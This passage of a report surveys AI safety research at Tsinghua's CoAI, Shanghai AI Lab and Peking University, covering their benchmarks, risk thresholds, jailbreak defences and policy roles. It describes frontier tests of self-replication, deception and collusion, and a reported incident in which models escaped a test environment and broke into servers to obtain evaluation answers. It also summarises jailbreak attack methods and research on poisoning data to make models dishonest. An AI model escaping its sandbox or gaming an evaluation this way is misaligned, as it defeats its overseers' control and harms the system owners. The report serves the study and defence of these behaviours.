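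### Tsinghua's role in CnAISDA

Tsinghua is much more visible in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of eight institutions launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Other members include Peking University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that Tsinghua is the network's main contact point.

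*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) goes further and calls Tsinghua the association's intellectual and organisational nucleus. It singles out four people who helped build the association: the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying, all at Tsinghua, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Huang is not among them. He could still be one of the ten experts listed on the association's website, but many of those hold leadership positions at the member institutions.

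CnAISDA also does a different kind of work from CoAI. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues judged that its main job was to represent China abroad, and they saw few signs that it would test models itself. They named CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as examples of members with substantial experience in safety evaluation. Tsinghua's importance in the network rests largely on its policy experts and their connections, so we can't credit it to Huang's laboratory just because the laboratory is at the same university.

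### Huang's part in policy discussion

Huang's one documented link to international discussion of AI safety under his own name is his listing as a contributor to SCAI's conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The conference led to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. CoAI's benchmarks belong to the first area. Huang's entry on the conference site is a short biography with no details of his contribution.

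The consensus is a research agenda, and Huang's known warning about advanced AI, in his 2024 lecture, was also addressed to researchers and proposed technical remedies. Yao and Xue, by contrast, have signed international statements on extreme risks and call for governments as well as laboratories to act. Huang may also have given officials advice that never became public. Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel for policy ideas in China and say they often advise senior leaders.

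## Comparison with Shanghai AI Lab and Peking University

Shanghai AI Lab has far more official standing than CoAI, and it ties its test results to a rule for when a developer should stop. Peking University's groups work on correcting models' answers and reading their internal states. CoAI has the closest commercial tie of the three, through its link to Zhipu. The three differ less in the dangers they study, since all work on both everyday harms and problems that grow with a model's abilities.

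| | Shanghai AI Lab | Peking University | CoAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form and backing | Government-backed research institution | Groups in a public university | Group in a public university |
| Safety research | Benchmarks, risk thresholds, tests of dangerous abilities | Correcting answers, alignment with society, reading internal states | Benchmarks, jailbreaks and defences |
| Representative result | None of 18 models crossed a "red line" (2025) | Researchers could read a model's beliefs from its internal activity | Short reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning for safety (2025) |
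| Link to a developer | Builds its own models | Joint paper with WeChat AI | Zhipu; joint paper with Huawei |
| Access to policy | Its director chairs TC260's AI safety group | Member of CnAISDA; Yang Yaodong contributed to a World Internet Conference report | Huang's listing at a Singapore conference |

### Shanghai AI Lab

Shanghai AI Lab exists mainly to support China's AI industry and make technical breakthroughs, and safety is not its stated focus, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do the work of foreign AI safety institutes. The lab runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models.

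Shanghai AI Lab's early safety benchmarks resemble CoAI's. SALAD-Bench covers critical infrastructure and psychological manipulation as well as chemical harm and malware. FLAMES is similar to SafetyBench in that it tests both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. The lab also built a method that rewrites requests as computer code to test whether a model's safety training still works, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*.

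The lab differs more from CoAI in its work on thresholds. In 2024 its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should advance in proportion to capability. A year later the lab and Concordia AI turned the idea into the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. The framework defines "red lines" as unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings of them. Assessors judge how close a model is to either line by considering where people will use it, who might cause harm with it and what it can do. For instance, a model that can fix mistakes in virus experiments is more worrying on a public website than in a supervised laboratory.

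Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes how the lab then tested 18 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The tests covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. In the self-replication test, an agent had to copy its own weights, code and operating environment to another machine without help. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use with monitoring. Those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled release. A developer should suspend work on any model in the red zone.

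No model reached the red zone, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Only some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the lab could not rule out that most were also in it for biology and chemistry. The biology and chemistry tests covered what models knew and whether they could find errors in experiments, so they fall short of showing that the models would help a person build a weapon.

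The reassuring result on cyberattacks is now out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to an evaluation, according to DeepTech深科技's *对话清华董胤蓬* (2026). Shanghai AI Lab had noticed that newer models in its 2025 sample already scored lower on safety for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

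In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated five of the seven areas with 13 newer models, including Zhipu's GLM-4.7. The 2025 round had no Zhipu model. They found that a model could become dishonest across many subjects after training on data that was only 1–5% bad. Of the remedies they tested, one training method cut the effect of manipulation on a model's opinions by up to 62%, but reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. CoAI had found much the same about warnings in prompts when it tested agents in 2024.

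AI Frontiers considered the 2025 assessment a significant step for China, where researchers had paid limited attention to strategic deception or weapons proliferation. The lab used evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, which makes its methods easier for foreign testers to follow.

The lab can also put its research directly to policymakers. Zhou, an author of the February 2026 update, chairs TC260's AI safety working group, so the lab can propose its thresholds there without an intermediary, though TC260 may choose others or none. At the working group's first meeting, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results, according to AI Safety in China. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference records that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic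 planning agency, had already presented the 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

People at Zhipu have worked with the lab's framework too. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for models whose weights anyone can download. They keep its red and yellow lines but want developers to act on warning signs earlier, because nobody can recall a model after release. The contributors are five people from Concordia AI and three from Zhipu (Wenbin Qiao, Xiaochen Wang and Chen Zhang). Huang is not among the contributors or the people thanked for feedback.

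Zhipu staff contributed to safety guidance from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. This is a better-documented case of outside safety work reaching the company than anything it is known to have taken from CoAI since 2024. The staff may have drawn on CoAI's work when they contributed. Their contribution does not show that Zhipu follows the guidance.

### Peking University

Yang Yaodong's alignment group at Peking University is best known for methods that change how models behave. One of them, weak-to-strong correction, is meant to address the problem that people may soon need to supervise models more capable than any they fully trust. The group trains a smaller model to improve a larger one's answers, on the theory that correcting a draft is easier than writing a good answer from scratch.

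In the original *Aligner* (2024), the smaller model corrects a complete answer. *Stream Aligner* (2025) describes a version that works sentence by sentence. The large model writes a sentence, and the smaller model copies it if it is good or rewrites it if it is wrong or toxic. The large model then continues from the corrected text, and the two repeat this until the answer is complete. Correcting a mistake early keeps the large model from basing the rest of its answer on it.

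The corrector learns from pairs of better and worse sentences, so it can fix only the kinds of fault it has learned to recognise. That is enough for toxic language and small errors, but if a much more capable model wrote a subtly dishonest plan, a weak corrector might copy it unchanged. The method is therefore more convincing as a way to fix today's faults than as a solution to the future problem it is named after.

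Yang has also written on *sociotechnical alignment*, which treats alignment as a social problem. A model can do exactly what its user wants and still harm other people, so alignment requires deciding whose interests the model should serve and how institutions should settle conflicts between those interests. CoAI's benchmarks mostly don't cover these issues, because their answer keys are based on the assumption that people agree on what is safe, and SafetyBench excludes political topics, on which people may disagree.

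The university's work on models' internal states comes from a different team, its Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, the team could decode a language model's "belief statuses" from its neural activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. The decoding was linear, meaning a weighted sum of those numbers was enough.

*Theory of mind* is the ability to track what others believe. If Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them while she is out, a reader with this ability knows that Anna still expects to find them in the drawer. The team took its result as a sign that language models have some of this ability. This matters for safety because a monitor might one day detect when a model's internal beliefs differ from what it tells a user. But reading a belief from the activations does not show that the model acts on it, so this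 remains early evidence.

Peking University has access to policy, but how much is hard to measure. It belongs to CnAISDA, and Yang is one of two Peking University contributors to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing. The contributor list includes anyone who supplied content or comments, so we can't tell how much he shaped the report. For Tsinghua, the list includes Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, but not Huang. Such lists are also a poor guide to an institution's influence. Shanghai AI Lab is missing from the 2026 list, although Qiao Yu, who represented the lab in World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, is listed under another institute.

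### CoAI's study of reasoning models

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye et al., 2025) shows what CoAI does well. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers. CoAI worked with Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab to study what kind of thinking best teaches such a model to refuse harmful requests.

They retrained four open models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They trained each version on about 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous. The versions differed in the reasoning that came before each refusal. They then asked each model 50 new harmful questions in three ways: plainly, in a persuasive rewording, and through an attack in which another model keeps revising the request based on the target's replies. A separate safety model judged the answers.

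The table gives averages across the four models. The last column combines tests of mathematics and programming.

| Reasoning in the training data | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Maths and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.8% | 2.0% | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1's ordinary reasoning | 40.8% | 1.9% | 64.0 |
| R1's reasoning, told to watch for risks (RealSafe) | 11.5% | 5.5% | 65.1 |
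| R1's reasoning, told to refuse at once | 5.7% | 7.5% | 62.7 |
| Short reasoning from GPT-4o | 6.8% | 6.9% | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o's checklist of eight harms | 4.2% | 9.4% | 64.1 |
| Fixed refusal, no reasoning | 31.5% | 4.8% | 56.0 |

The models gained surprisingly little from R1's ordinary reasoning, even though a filter had removed responses that looked unsafe. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to a pattern they call "weak vacillation". When asked to play a villain who explains how to make a bomb, R1 would firmly refuse to explain the bomb but hesitate over playing the villain. Because this hesitation is harmless in itself, the filter kept responses that contained it, and their share of the examples doubled from 33% to 66%. Models trained on those examples learned to go along with part of a harmful request. In a smaller experiment, removing every other bad pattern brought no improvement,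 but removing weak vacillation as well cut successful attacks from 45% to 21%.

Short reasoning and the checklist did about as well as the best long reasoning. With only 50 questions, differences of a point or two mean little. GPT-4o wrote the short reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 the long, so the comparison changed the teacher as well as the length. In a check on the 7-billion-parameter model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the short reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro the long. Length again made no difference, with attacks succeeding 14.7% of the time in both cases, but that rate was twice as high as with the original teachers.

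Some reasoning was still necessary. Attacks on the smallest model succeeded 63.3% of the time with or without the fixed refusal. The fixed refusal protected Qwen3-14B almost completely, but that model's coding score fell from 63.9 to 25.9.

The result is practical because short reasoning is cheaper to produce and run, and CoAI released its code and data. The work also shows the limits of a university group. Zhang and colleagues ran their follow-up experiments only on the smallest model because they lacked computing power, and they left reinforcement learning, another common way of training models, to later work. Their acknowledgements name Chinese state science funds, so CoAI also receives some public money, but it lacks Shanghai AI Lab's official role.

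### Other safety teams at Tsinghua

Tsinghua has several safety teams with separate histories. The Statistical AI and Learning Group (TSAIL), led by Zhu Jun, is probably the easiest to confuse with CoAI. Dong Yinpeng trained there and is now an assistant professor in Tsinghua's College of AI. He began studying safety around 2017, when he learned that noise too faint for people to see could make an image-recognition system badly wrong. He later developed attacks on face recognition and self-driving systems, and then on large models. He told DeepTech深科技 that OpenAI used his team's attacks to test its o1 model. That would be clearer influence abroad than anything on record for CoAI, though the claim rests on his own account.

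Dong now studies loss of control, including whether a model that notices human monitoring would try to escape it. He sees early signs worth studying, such as deception, but thinks no frontier model is fully out of control.

Dong's work on reasoning may be compatible with CoAI's, though the two appear to conflict. His method, STAIR, has a model think slowly before deciding whether a request is safe, because some harmful requests are hard even for people to spot. He says this reduces the loss of ability that safety training often causes. CoAI found that a brief check is enough, but it tested requests that are plainly harmful once the disguise is gone. Its result doesn't settle whether a request whose danger takes some working out, such as one step of a larger plot, needs longer thought.

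The two teams also build on each other's work. The RealSafe instruction in CoAI's study comes from a paper that Dong co-wrote. CoAI's firmer wording halved the rate of successful attacks, but the retrained models refused more harmless requests and did slightly worse at maths and coding, so a developer might reasonably choose either instruction.

Tsinghua's Natural Language Processing Lab (THUNLP), which Concordia AI counts separately from CoAI, was also among the groups with a major research honour on the 2024 list. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research has argued that developers must align agents with the limits of their surroundings, time and money as well as with human intentions. Work is often credited only to the university, and attributing it to CoAI would be a guess. For example, AI Safety in China did not specify which Tsinghua laboratory was responsible for the security framework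 for the agent software OpenClaw that the university published with Ant Group in 2026.

### Present-day harms and catastrophic risk

Only some of the three institutions' work fits a split in which CoAI studies the harms of today's chatbots and the other two study catastrophe. For example, SafetyBench includes questions on mental health and ethics, whereas Shanghai AI Lab tests whether models can copy themselves or hide their abilities. CoAI has no well-known equivalent of those two tests.

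Much of the other work at Shanghai AI Lab and Peking University concerns more ordinary problems. FLAMES is about harmlessness and harmony, and the lab's collusion test is about online fraud. Peking University researchers worked with WeChat AI on hidden triggers that make shopping agents misbehave, which is a conventional security problem. Conversely, CoAI built Agent-SafetyBench, and Huang has lectured on controlling systems more intelligent than people. But many of the failures in that benchmark are everyday ones, so it is only a partial exception to CoAI's usual focus.

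CoAI mostly tests whether a model stays safe when a user or a faulty tool could cause it to do harm. Shanghai AI Lab does this too, but it also measures whether a model is capable of carrying out an attack. Testing behavior alone can miss this capability, because a model that refuses every request to hack a server may still be very good at hacking.

That matters a great deal for Zhipu, which releases GLM models for anyone to download. Tse and colleagues point out that users can remove the safeguards from such models, and that even well-meant retraining can weaken them. CoAI's ability to train models to refuse is useful, but after a release the refusals last only as long as users leave them in place. To decide whether a model is safe to release, Zhipu also needs to know what the model could do without its safeguards.
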